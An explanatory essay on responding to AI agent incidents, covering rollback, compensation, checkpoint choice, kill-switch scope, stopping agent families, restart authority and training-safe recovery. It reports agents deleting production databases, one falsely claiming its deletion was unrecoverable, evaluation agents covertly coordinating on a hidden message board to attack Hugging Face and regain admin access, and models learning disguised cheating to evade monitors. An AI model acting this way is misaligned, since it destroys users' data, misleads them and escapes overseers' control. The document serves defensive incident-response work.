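Rewinding an agent's session is easy, because software can always truncate the transcript. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that how much of the agent's effect on the outside world can be reversed depends on which actions it took. Research has mostly neglected this problem. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys, only 27 offer any kind of rollback, and few of those reverse effects outside the session.

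### What a rewound agent forgets

A rewind also removes the agent's record of what it has done, so the agent may do it again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. Its framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent requests the transfer again. The bank rejects any transfer whose reference number it has seen before, but the model generates a new number on the second attempt, so the bank processes the request as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

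Zheng and colleagues tested this with a coding agent and simulated services. The agent repeated the action in all 10 runs that they restored from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The sample is small, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything unusual in the set-up. The researchers also found user reports of repeated or leftover effects in 12 agent frameworks, including emails that CrewAI sent twice.

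Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the session. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log. If the request matches an earlier one in substance, the system returns the saved result instead of repeating the action. If it differs, for example in the recipient, the system blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not built this, and the second model could misjudge a request.

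Telling the agent what happened is simpler. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and gives it a memory of its earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) sends the agent back with a lesson about what went wrong. Both are meant for agents that are stuck, but a similar message could tell the migration agent that 40 customers have already received an email. The model may ignore a warning, so a log that can block the duplicate email is safer.

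### Techniques for undoing

Version control systems such as Git keep every saved version of a project's files, so an engineer can return to any of them. To undo an agent's change, the engineer has to name that change rather than just go back one version. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) went back one version after a colleague had saved later work, which removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

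A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database can cancel a transaction until the program commits it. If the migration agent converts each table in its own transaction, killing it halfway through the seventh table leaves that table in its old form, but the first six stay converted. Putting all ten tables in one transaction would make the whole migration easy to cancel, but it could lock the tables for as long as the agent works. Some databases commit structural changes immediately, so those changes can't be cancelled.

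A harness can save a snapshot before each risky call. Waghmare and Sufi recommend treating the call as irreversible if the snapshot fails, and in their tests the harness then withheld the edit. They say something can be restored exactly only if the company has a complete record of the earlier state, the person or program doing the repair already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside the company has seen or acted on the change. The migration company can probably meet all three conditions for a table that only its own staff use, but it can't meet the third for an email, even with a backup.

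Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 real agent tools by how far their effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible, but these labels are drafts. When one of them reviewed 148 tools with AI help, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75. He judged the effects of another 67 to be harder to undo than the drafts indicated. A company should therefore test any method of undoing its own tools' effects before relying on it.

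An idempotency key is a unique label that lets a server discard a repeated request. It prevents a duplicate but doesn't reverse anything. The key has to stay the same when the request is retried, so the harness should derive it from the task and store it outside the session. If the model makes up the key, it may use a different one on the retry, and the server will then carry out the request twice, as with Bob's $1,000.

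A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an effect that nobody can erase. The idea goes back to the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 for long database jobs. A saga splits a job into steps T1, T2 and so on, and gives each step a compensating action C1, C2 and so on. If the job fails after step T3, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order. For a trip booking, that could mean cancelling the hire car, then the hotel, then the flight.

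Several systems adapt sagas to agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) records which steps depend on which and uses this to order the compensating actions. *Atomix* (2026) labels each effect of an abandoned job "clean" if the compensation succeeded, "leaked" if something irreversible had already gone out, and "unresolved" if, for example, the compensation failed. These labels would suit an incident report, since they separate what the company has fixed from what it has not.

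Compensation can succeed and still miss part of the harm. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this "phantom compensation", in which the agent's own effect is offset but a consequence that no program controls remains. A customer who received a wrong email might cancel an order, and a correction won't reinstate the order. *Cordon* (2026) therefore holds outside effects until the work has passed its checks. If the migration agent's harness had queued its emails until all ten tables were converted, the company could have deleted the queue. Queuing delays every message and doesn't suit an agent that needs replies to continue.

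Outside services could make undoing easier. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each service offer an undo call and state its limits, such as a deadline or a payment it won't refund. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services accept a label for the agent's whole task and revert everything done under that label. Most services today offer much less.

### How well retries work

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business tasks such as renewing a subscription. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, in which a server carried out an action but its confirmation never reached the agent. In the main study, which used two small open models, agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. Of the tasks they completed normally, they completed only 46.72% with the fault. Agents that simply retried ended up duplicating an action in 53.33% of trials.

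Idempotency keys raised the success rate from 42.77% to 53.49%, a modest gain because only 3 of the 12 tasks used a server that checked them. When Sah and colleagues made every server check the keys in a further test with two commercial models, success rose from 33.20% to 97.24% and the duplicates disappeared. The lack of server support had caused most of the failures, and a company can choose or change its servers more easily than it can improve a model's judgement.

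### Repairing the migration

The quickest way to undo the table changes is to restore last night's backup over the six tables, but this erases everything customers and staff have written since. Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem on text files that a colleague had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all four versions they tried. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, kept the edit in all four if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, a person had to decide.

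A database needs the same treatment, row by row. Suppose that one of the six tables holds 10,000 customer addresses and that the agent split each address into street, city and postcode. Since then, 30 customers have moved and 12 new ones have joined. The company can repair the table like this:

1. Block other programs from writing to the table during the repair.
2. Load a backup from just before the migration into a separate database, where it can't overwrite anything.
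3. Run the agent's conversion script on a copy of that backup, to find out what the agent wrote in each row.
4. Add the old address column back to the live table. In the 9,970 rows that still hold what the agent wrote, fill it from the backup.
5. In the other 42 rows, build the old-style address from the current street, city and postcode.
6. Check that the table has 10,012 rows, then remove the new columns and let the other programs write again.

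Restoring the backup directly would have lost all 42 changes. If a customer had closed an account in the meantime, the repair should also leave that row deleted. Step 4 uses a conditional update, which changes a row only if it still holds the expected value. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on a small database, this restored the right row when other rows had changed, and did nothing when somebody had since edited the same row. Step 1 is needed because they did not test what happens when people write to the database during the repair.

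If one table refers to another, the company should restore them in the reverse of the order the agent converted them. If the six conversions are correct and the agent's only fault was the emails, the company should also consider converting the last four tables instead, which may be quicker and safer than reversing the six.

To correct the emails, the company first gets the list of recipients from the mail server's log. It can then send each recipient one correction that explains what was false and what to do about it. The correction should carry its own idempotency key, so that a retry doesn't send it twice. Someone should also look for customers who have already acted on the original email, for example by cancelling an order, and contact them individually.

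The migration agent's false memory note needs to be corrected before another session starts. The corrected note should also record that the company has restored the tables and that the 40 customers have had both emails. Otherwise the next migration agent may start by emailing them again. Microsoft had a similar problem with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. The agent found a customer's password or key in a code repository and saved it to memory with a reminder never to use it. Microsoft reports that by then the secret had also reached sub-agents and investigation notes. Deleting the copies could not make it secret again, so a leaked credential should be replaced.

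### Repair after a kill, a pause or a quarantine

| | Kill | Pause | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | Outcome may be unknown | Usually complete, if the pause waited for it | Complete, refused or cut off |
| Plan and progress | Only what the harness had saved | Intact | Intact, if the company copied them |
| Access needed for repair | Still valid, unless revoked | Still valid | Revoked, so the repair needs another account |

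After a kill, the hardest problem is dealing with the action it interrupted. Sah and colleagues tested faults that struck partway through four multi-part tasks. Retrying never succeeded, with or without idempotency keys. Checking the current state before acting succeeded in 25.89% of cases, all in the one task where the agent could see the half-finished result and had a way to complete it. In another task, a lock file left by Git blocked any further change. An engineer should therefore inspect the seventh table before rerunning anything. Compensating actions need the same check, since refunding a payment that never went through creates a new error.

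An agent's actions are easiest to undo after a pause between tool calls, because the transcript lists every completed action and the next one hasn't begun. Freezing the agent in the middle of a call, like killing it, leaves doubt about whether the call took effect. In a quarantine, revoking the agent's credentials also disables any compensating actions (those that reverse earlier ones) that use the same credentials. The company should give the person or program doing the repair a separate account that can change only the affected tables.

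A paused agent still has its plan and transcript, but it probably can't be relied on to repair its own mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models on 129 errors that agents had made without prompting. Each model took over right after an error. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all the models, agents corrected about 2% of errors, whether or not they were told that they had made an error or where it was. A repair plan raised this to 11%.

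An agent that completes its task may not have repaired the original error. In one set of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Some agents also later undid their own corrections.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: agents using a desktop computer recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors by themselves. The difference is probably due to the kind of error. A misplaced click is easy to notice and reverse, while Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had changed stored data, often with a success message. The migration agent's errors also changed stored data, so a person should write the repair plan and check the tables themselves afterwards. The system in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some help with the plan. It generates several plans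 and ranks them with a model trained on people's preferences. Human judges rated the resulting repairs above those of an unassisted agent.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent then told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of his database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

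Fortune (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which Lemkin retrieved the data manually. Both accounts rely largely on his own posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. In both, the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. It may have made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery feature. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding a database he could still restore. An operator in his position should test the platform's recovery tools, or ask the platform's staff, before relying on an agent's claim that data is gone.

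Replit's rollback was also broad. According to a description quoted by The Stack, it reverts the user's own edits, database changes and the AI's conversation context across the whole development environment. This keeps the session, files and data consistent but discards good work done since the checkpoint. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation probably matters most, because an agent can't delete a production database it has no access to.

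### Choosing a checkpoint

The best checkpoint to restore is the last one before the fault, because an earlier one discards good work and a later one brings the fault back. If investigators know that the migration agent read a malicious web page at step 12, they can restore the checkpoint taken after step 11. Often they know only that the agent was behaving properly at the start and misbehaving by step 40.

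Operators can find when the corruption began by repeatedly halving the range of steps they need to search. If the agent took 40 steps, they first run a copy of the checkpoint from step 20 in isolation. If it misbehaves, the corruption came earlier, so they try step 10 next. Otherwise they try step 30. Six tests are enough to search all 40 steps. The method assumes that a corrupt agent stays corrupt and that the test reveals it, but a dormant instruction may have no effect during a test. Repeating each test helps. If a corrupt checkpoint passes 20% of the time, the chance that it passes three runs in a row is 0.8%, provided the runs are independent.

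Rolling the agent back a short way may be enough to undo ordinary mistakes. *When to Intervene?* found that agents mostly recognised an error about one step after making it, but this covers only the errors they recognised. The checkpoint also has to be a workable place to restart, and one taken midway through a table conversion may not be, even if it contains no errors.

When tests can't settle the matter, the company can compare how much time it expects to lose with each option. Suppose redoing a step takes 15 minutes, and restoring a corrupt checkpoint causes a second incident that takes 20 hours to resolve. Investigators think there is a 70% chance that the corruption began at step 30 or later, a 25% chance that it began between steps 12 and 29, and a 5% chance that it began earlier.

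| Checkpoint | Work to redo | Chance it is corrupt | Expected cost of a second incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 29 | 2.75 hours | 30% | 6 hours | 8.75 hours |
| After step 11 | 7.25 hours | 5% | 1 hour | 8.25 hours |
| The start | 10 hours | 0% | 0 hours | 10 hours |

Step 11 is narrowly the best choice. If the company would lose only 10 hours to a second incident, step 29 is better, at 5.75 hours against 7.75 for step 11. The probabilities are guesses, but writing them down lets the company see which guess its decision depends on.

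This calculation applies to the agent's session. The company doesn't have to restore its data to the same point, and usually shouldn't, because other people have been using it. The company can rewind the session to step 11, repair the tables row by row and tell the agent about the difference.

Going back too far does the most harm when the only checkpoint is an old backup. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that manages customer reservations. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's delete command. The command took effect immediately and had no undo, although the same deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours.

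Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. A report in the AI Incident Database describes its staff rebuilding the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, which they expected to take weeks. Railway then recovered the database, apparently in full, and now holds every deletion for 48 hours. Any reservations taken in the meantime would have existed only in the rebuilt system, so even a complete recovery could have left PocketOS with two databases to merge.

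## How many agents to stop at once

The PocketOS agent could delete the company's database because it had found an access token on disk. Any other agent able to read that disk could have used the same token, so stopping one agent would not have removed the danger. An operator therefore has to decide how many agents to stop as well as what to do to each.

An intervention's scope, or how much it covers, is a separate choice from its severity. The migration company could kill a single request or merely pause every agent it runs. Suppose its migration agent has started three helper agents to test the converted tables and shares an email account with the agent that answers customers' questions.

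| Scope | What the company would stop | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The next email | The agent, which can make another request |
| One session | This migration | The agent's other sessions |
| One agent | All the migration agent's sessions | The helpers, and other agents with the same credentials |
| Agents sharing a credential | The migration and customer-service agents | Agents that log in another way |
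| Agents sharing a model | Every agent built on that model | Agents on other models that load the same false note |
| Whole organisation | Every agent the company runs | Work that outside systems have already accepted |

How many agents to stop depends on the cause. If a malicious web page misled the migration agent, the company needs to stop the sessions that read the page. If somebody stole the email password, it needs to stop everything that logs in with it. If the model itself tends to ignore limits, every agent built on it is suspect. The company usually doesn't know the cause when the alert fires, so it has to judge how far the trouble could have spread.

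### Scoped stops in one product

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers an Agent Kill Switch that can stop a request, a session, an agent instance or a whole tenant (one customer's share of the platform). The switch works at the model proxies, the servers that carry requests between agents and models. MuleSoft says that once an instance is stopped, no proxy will carry its traffic and neighbouring agents will refuse its requests. A single Restore command returns the instance to its earlier state.

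MuleSoft publishes no test results with these claims. It also claims that on most platforms an operator can stop an agent only by tearing down the environment it shares with healthy agents. That probably overstates the problem, since Control Room can stop a single job and JetStream Security advertises a switch for stopping a single agent.

None of the four scopes matches a group of agents that share a credential. If a password were stolen, an operator would have to stop the affected instances one by one or stop the whole tenant, and would still need to revoke the password. MuleSoft estimates that a false alarm causes a few seconds of downtime, but this holds only if somebody spots the mistake within seconds and no other agent has reacted to the missing replies.

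### What one agent passes to others

When an agent delegates part of its task, each sub-agent runs its own loop, possibly on another machine, so killing the migration agent's process may leave its three sub-agents running.

The parent may also have issued credentials to its helpers, and revoking the parent's own key may not cancel them. NHIMG recommends revoking the parent's identity and, at the same time, every credential path it issued. It also warns that when several agents share one account, ending one agent's session may leave the others' access open. The migration company has this problem with its email account, because it can't change the password without also cutting off customer service. Giving each agent its own credential, as TechRadar's article on the October guide recommends, would let the company cut off one agent at a time.

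The migration agent's queued emails and stored notes will also outlast it, and other programs and agents can still act on them.

Tracing all this during an incident takes time. Saul (2026), who heads AWS's customer incident response team, advises companies to list in advance their agents' keys, delegation tokens and trust relationships between services.

### When other agents need the one that stopped

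Stopping more agents can also do harm. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of agents that writes a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work, B finds news and company filings, C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and D analyses the trends. A then combines the results.

Suppose an operator stops C. D then has no figures, so it may fail, wait, keep requesting them, or take a revenue figure from one of B's news articles. Someone will notice if the report never arrives, but a finished report with the wrong revenue could reach an investor before anyone realises that C was offline.

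Stopping one agent can multiply requests if others keep retrying. Suppose A tries a task three times, each attempt calls a helper that tries three times, and each of those tries calls a program that also tries three times. If every try fails because C is stopped, the task produces 27 requests. A may also assume that C has crashed and start a replacement with the same instructions, which undoes the stop.

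The harness can prevent much of this by sending A a message that an operator has stopped C and that A must not retry. Since A may ignore the message, the harness should also block any attempt to start a replacement. Programs that rely on C need a fallback, such as leaving the revenue section blank for a person to fill in. Saul recommends working out in advance what a company can isolate without breaking production, and what it would cost to do nothing.

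### Stopping a parent and its children

If the operator stops the helpers first, the parent can replace them. If the operator kills the parent first, the only complete list of helpers may disappear with it. Suspending the parent before doing anything else avoids both problems, provided that the suspension also prevents it from starting new agents. The rest can then follow in this order:

1. Copy the parent's list of children and compare it with the harness's records, the job queue and the system that issues credentials. Repeat this for any child that can start agents of its own.
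2. Stop all the children at the same time, and revoke the whole family's credentials in parallel.
3. Cancel the family's queued work and scheduled tasks.
4. Notify the agents and programs that depend on the family.
5. Search again for anything that started in the meantime, and repeat until a search finds nothing.

The company can then decide whether to terminate the parent or keep it for investigation.

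Stopping the children one by one while the parent runs can leave more agents running than at the start. If an operator takes 10 seconds to stop each of 20 children and the parent starts a new agent every 5 seconds, 40 new agents will be running by the time the operator has stopped the original 20.

The order should change if one child is doing serious and irreversible harm, such as sending customer records to a stranger. The operator should stop that child immediately and, if possible, suspend the parent at the same time. It might be better to let a helper finish a harmless database change that is already under way.

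### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, built on several models, on a cyber-security evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked with a Redwood Research employee and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

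A list of suspects drawn up when the attack began would soon have been out of date. By then, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. About 700 agents took part in total, so at least 160 or so must have arrived more recently. METR found that agents discovering the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

Stopping the leaders might not have been enough either. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 agents METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. But most assignments came from elsewhere, and other coordinators became more active as this one's share fell.

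Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July, after many runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified. The loss of the coordinators may not explain the drop, because many ordinary participants' runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and the agents had also failed to find what they were looking for.

The board also preserved what individual agents had learned. About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent working on the same task as its founder received a dossier of the founder's research. METR notes that resetting an agent's environment would have returned its memory to an earlier state but left its messages in place. Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that shared services had given supposedly separate runs a common memory. He recommends that companies examine any storage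 that several runs can write to as carefully as they would a channel built for agents to communicate.

### How OpenAI widened the stop

OpenAI's technical report records a series of increasingly broad interventions, starting before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What carried on or came back |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the evaluation run need not stop | Agents' use of a shared internal service, until it failed on 4 July |
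| 5 July | The shared service and the agents' credentials | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents created a new message board the next day |
| 20 July | The ExploitGym evaluation | Other work with the same family of research models |
| 23 July | All known work with that family | Derivative models, and one little-used version of the model |
| 25 July | Training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives | The little-used version, until OpenAI found it on 29 July |

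On 5 July, responders took a compromised server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the credentials. That scope was reasonable for a compromised server. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet recognise the importance of the agents' communication. Raftari points out that evaluations resumed before anyone had put the warnings together. The agents therefore returned to a repaired server where they could still cooperate.

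Stopping only the model mainly responsible would also have been too narrow. Agents built on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents built on a third model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

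In an evaluation, this is a reason to stop many agents at once at the first sign of cooperation. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, so stopping every agent would have halted mostly uninvolved runs. But the loss would have been limited to computing time and delayed research, since no customer was waiting for the results.

### Pausing the similar agents

Practice 6 of the October guide treats agents known to be involved more severely than agents that resemble them. According to National Law Review, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. They should also revoke any credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove hidden communication channels. Practice 5 calls for investigating whether similar agents were involved or have the same control failure.

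The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover control failures and monitors that break down or are tampered with. If a monitor fails, the operator may have to stop every agent it watched, even if none has misbehaved.

A pause can reasonably cover more agents than a kill because a mistaken pause does less harm. If pausing an agent for an hour delays $50 of work, and an affected agent would do $5,000 of damage in that hour, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the agent is affected exceeds 1%. The chance was far higher among the agents established on OpenAI's message board, where more than 90% joined the attack, but few companies' agents will have that much contact with one another.

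Deciding which agents count as similar is harder. They might share a model, a task, a harness or access to the same systems. In the OpenAI incident, a search for agents with access to the shared service would have found the GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which a search by model could have missed. If the company doesn't know which shared feature matters, it can start with the broadest one it can't rule out.

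The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) focuses more on the risk of stopping too much, which it calls "excessive system-wide suspension". It recommends isolating the smallest possible unit, for example by replacing one model or disconnecting one outside service while everything else keeps running.

According to the institute, this is difficult with agents because they may change the services they use or alter their plan partway through a task. Responders have traditionally isolated a device, a server or an account, which they could do because a system's parts stayed much the same. With an agent, they may not know which part to isolate and may shut down the whole agent.

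The framework therefore classifies organisations by whether they can observe and control what an AI system does. An organisation with control but poor observation tends to overreact because it can't find the cause. One with good observation and no control can identify the fault but can't intervene. In the institute's invented example, a planning agent reads a report containing a malicious instruction and ships an unauthorised order from a warehouse at night. If the company has good observation and control, it blocks the shipment and keeps its other operations running.

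The two approaches differ partly because they are written for different readers. The American guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, while the Japanese framework is for organisations that use AI in their business, where a broad stop may interrupt orders and payments. The American approach is also easier to follow when information is poor, and an operator can't wait for a long investigation before choosing how many agents to stop. METR's investigation took six days at OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of model use, and it still relied heavily on AI analysis that METR says is often unreliable.

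If agents could have exchanged messages or files, it is safer to pause them all and release each one when evidence shows it wasn't involved. The migration company could pause the helpers and the customer-service agent, then release the customer-service agent once its logs show that it never loaded the false note. Stopping fewer agents makes sense from the start if separate credentials, storage and logs already show that the others could not have been involved. The Japanese framework also anticipates AI systems judging how far an incident has spread. That could save hours, but METR's experience is a reason to have a person check the result before releasing an agent.

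### Stand-down drills

A company can test before an incident whether its stops cover everything they should. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can't reach any system. The drill has to involve agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. The article argues that organisations should withhold system access from agents until they are sure the agents will stop.

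Small failure rates matter more in a team. If each agent stops correctly 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 50 agents in a team will stop in only about 61% of drills (0.99^50). Failures may also have a common cause. One faulty gateway could leave all 50 running, and testing a single agent through a different gateway would not reveal the fault.

The migration company could run its drill on a copy of the database with a test mail server. It would let the migration agent start its helpers and queue some emails, then order a stop without warning. Staff would try every credential the agents had held and check the database and mail logs for new activity. They would keep watching for at least a day, in case a scheduled task started a new session overnight. They would also check how the customer-service agent behaved when the others stopped replying. MuleSoft recommends a smaller drill,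 in which customers practise killing and restoring an agent that isn't in production.

The article proposes the drill but reports no results from one. A drill can also test only the connections that exist at the time. OpenAI's agents created their message board in a service meant for something else, so a drill before 8 July would not have found the board. A company should therefore repeat the drill after its agents have worked together for some time, and whenever it gives them a new tool or a new place to store files.

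## Who may stop an agent, and what must be checked before it resumes

A stand-down drill tests the controls, but in a real incident someone has to order the stop, often at night and with little evidence, and someone has to decide when the agents may start again. It makes sense to give these decisions to different people. Pausing an agent by mistake usually causes some delay, but a mistaken restart puts it back to work with its old access and the same fault.

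### Many people to stop, few to restart

A company can avoid delays in stopping an agent by letting monitors and junior staff pause it without asking anyone. The first person or program to notice trouble is seldom the most senior. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If the migration agent starts emailing customers at 3 a.m. and the engineer on duty needs 20 minutes to reach an executive for permission to pause it, the agent can make 600 calls in the meantime, at one every 2 seconds.

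A restart is rarely as urgent as a stop, and by then the company has had time to look at the evidence. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guide advises organisations to start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Leaders don't have to approve every run separately, since one risk assessment can cover several, according to National Law Review. The executive who signs may also be responsible for the delayed product, so it is safer if someone outside the project confirms the technical checks and the executive decides only whether to accept the remaining risk.

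OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted in August 2026 for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule still depends on people following it. In the September incident, someone stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. If that alert was of the highest priority, the run continued for five times as long as the rule allows. Even 30 minutes is long enough for a fast agent to do harm. A monitor that paused the agent first, then gave the teams 30 minutes to release it, would remove most of that risk. OpenAI seems to be moving toward this approach, since Axios' *The scramble to build AI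 kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### The cost of easy stops

Letting anyone stop an agent can cause needless outages, and IT Brew points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. The time lost to mistaken stops also depends on how quickly someone can release the agent. Suppose 20 people can pause a company's agents and each makes one mistake every three months, for a total of 80 mistaken pauses a year. The company loses 20 hours of work a year if the engineer on duty can release the agent in 15 minutes, but 80 days if every release has to wait a day for an executive.

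Most of the outage in this example comes from the restart rule, so the company should reserve senior approval for real incidents and let the engineer on duty release an agent after a false alarm. OpenAI's session monitor already leaves that decision to the user. But a busy engineer may call a real incident a false alarm to avoid the paperwork, so the company can require a written reason for each release and have someone else check a sample.

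How widely a stop applies also matters. ServiceNow's *AI control what happens when AI gets turned off* describes a government order that led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order apparently concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Businesses that relied on the models lost access regardless of how they judged the risk.

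The decision to stop an agent is easier when there is a good fallback. Guidance for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, reproduced on myctrl.tools, recommends protocols for limiting disruption, such as using backup systems, when an organisation takes a system out of service. An engineer who knows that staff can answer customers' questions themselves will hesitate less before pausing the customer-service agent.

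Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) looks for an emergency plan that sets the threshold for acting, names an incident commander (the person who directs the response) and includes a round-the-clock duty roster. It also looks for at least one full live drill in the past 12 months. For the migration company, the division of authority might look like this:

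| Action | Who may order it | Who may let work resume |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one session | The monitor, the user or any engineer | The engineer on duty after a false alarm; otherwise the incident commander |
| Pause every agent that shares a credential | The monitor on a severe alert, or the engineer on duty | The incident commander |
| Terminate an agent or revoke its access | The engineer on duty | An executive, after an independent check |
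| Stop every agent in the company | The incident commander, or two engineers together | An executive, one group of agents at a time |

### What to check before a restart

Practice 7 of the October guide covers recovery. National Law Review's summary lists the parts of this practice, and the migration company could apply them in the following order after copying the evidence.

The company first rebuilds the agent from verified baselines, which are copies it has confirmed are sound. The guide's examples are model weights, harness code, container images (the templates for the agent's sandbox) and tool configurations. A company that rents its model can't rebuild the weights, but it can select a fixed version if the provider offers one. The examples don't include long-term memory, so the company should add it to the list. Otherwise, the rebuilt migration agent would still load the false note about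 the legal team.

It then patches any vulnerability the agent exploited, or reports it to whoever can, and replaces any password the agent found.

The company next confirms that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted destinations, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. Staff need to test these controls as well as read their settings. They can have a test agent try to contact a forbidden address, alter a protected table and send an email without approval, then order a stop and time how long it takes. TechRadar reports a case in which an assumption went untested. Anthropic's models were told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet.

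The fourth check is whether the new controls would have caught the incident. The company can test this without running the agent again by feeding the recorded tool calls to the gateway and the transcript to the monitor. But the monitor may be inconsistent. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had 10 chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. One successful replay proves little, so the company should run several. It should also vary the incident, for example by having the agent send customer data in smaller pieces, because a rule written for one transcript may catch nothing else.

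Monitoring can catch an incident without anyone stopping it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. But in June, on-call staff had looked at an early warning and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A replay of the incident should therefore include the people who receive the alert and decide how to respond.

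Finally, the company documents its decision to resume and the risk it has accepted, and prepares an after-action report. A useful entry for the migration agent would name the executive who accepted the risk and give specifics: "We corrected the note and the two items we know the agent derived from it. Another skill may still contain the false approval. The agent may draft emails but not send them until 1 March." Anyone who reads this entry will know that the agent should stop if it tries to send an email in February.

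### Recovering a model that is still in training

For incidents during training, Practice 7 calls for "training-safe recovery", which doesn't reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Restarting a deployed agent doesn't change its model's weights, but in reinforcement learning every reward can change them, so a careless recovery can have either effect.

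The first danger is that resuming training will reinforce misbehavior that earned a high reward. If an agent broke into a server to find the answers to a test and the grader gave it full marks, that attempt may still be in the training data, and training on it would make similar break-ins more likely. Before resuming the run, the developer has to remove such attempts and, if the model has already learned from them, restore a copy of the weights saved before it did.

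The second danger comes from punishing whatever the monitor catches. Suppose a model can approach a task in three ways. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time. Cheating openly always fools the grader, but the monitor catches it 90% of the time. Disguised cheating also fools the grader, and the monitor catches it only 10% of the time. If the model earns 1 for an uncaught success and 0 otherwise, its average rewards are:

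- honest work: 0.3
- open cheating: 0.1
- disguised cheating: 0.9

Training would push this model towards disguised cheating. Alerts would fall, and the developer might take the drop as proof that the recovery had worked. Repairing the grader so that it rewards neither kind of cheating would make honest work the model's best option. Keeping at least one monitor out of the reward calculation also helps, because the model is then not directly trained to evade it.

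OpenAI's August statement describes better reward models that detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training against attempts to exploit weaknesses in graders or oversight. It doesn't say whether the monitors' verdicts also affect rewards, so an outside reader can't tell how far OpenAI's recovery avoided the second danger.

### How OpenAI brought its work back

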